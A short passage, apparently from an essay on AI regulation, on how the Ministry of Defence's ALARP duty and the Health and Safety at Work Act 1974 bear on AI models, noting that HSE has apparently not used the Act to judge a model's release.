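British law covers some uses of these models. The Ministry of Defence's ALARP duty covers military equipment that contains one, and HSE can apply the 1974 Act to an employer who lets one control dangerous machinery. Each duty concerns a particular use, so somebody can define the hazards and the people exposed to them. The Act also requires employers to protect people outside their workforce, so far as is reasonably practicable, from risks created by their business. That wording is broad enough to cover an AI company operating in Britain, but HSE does not appear to have used it to judge the release of a model.
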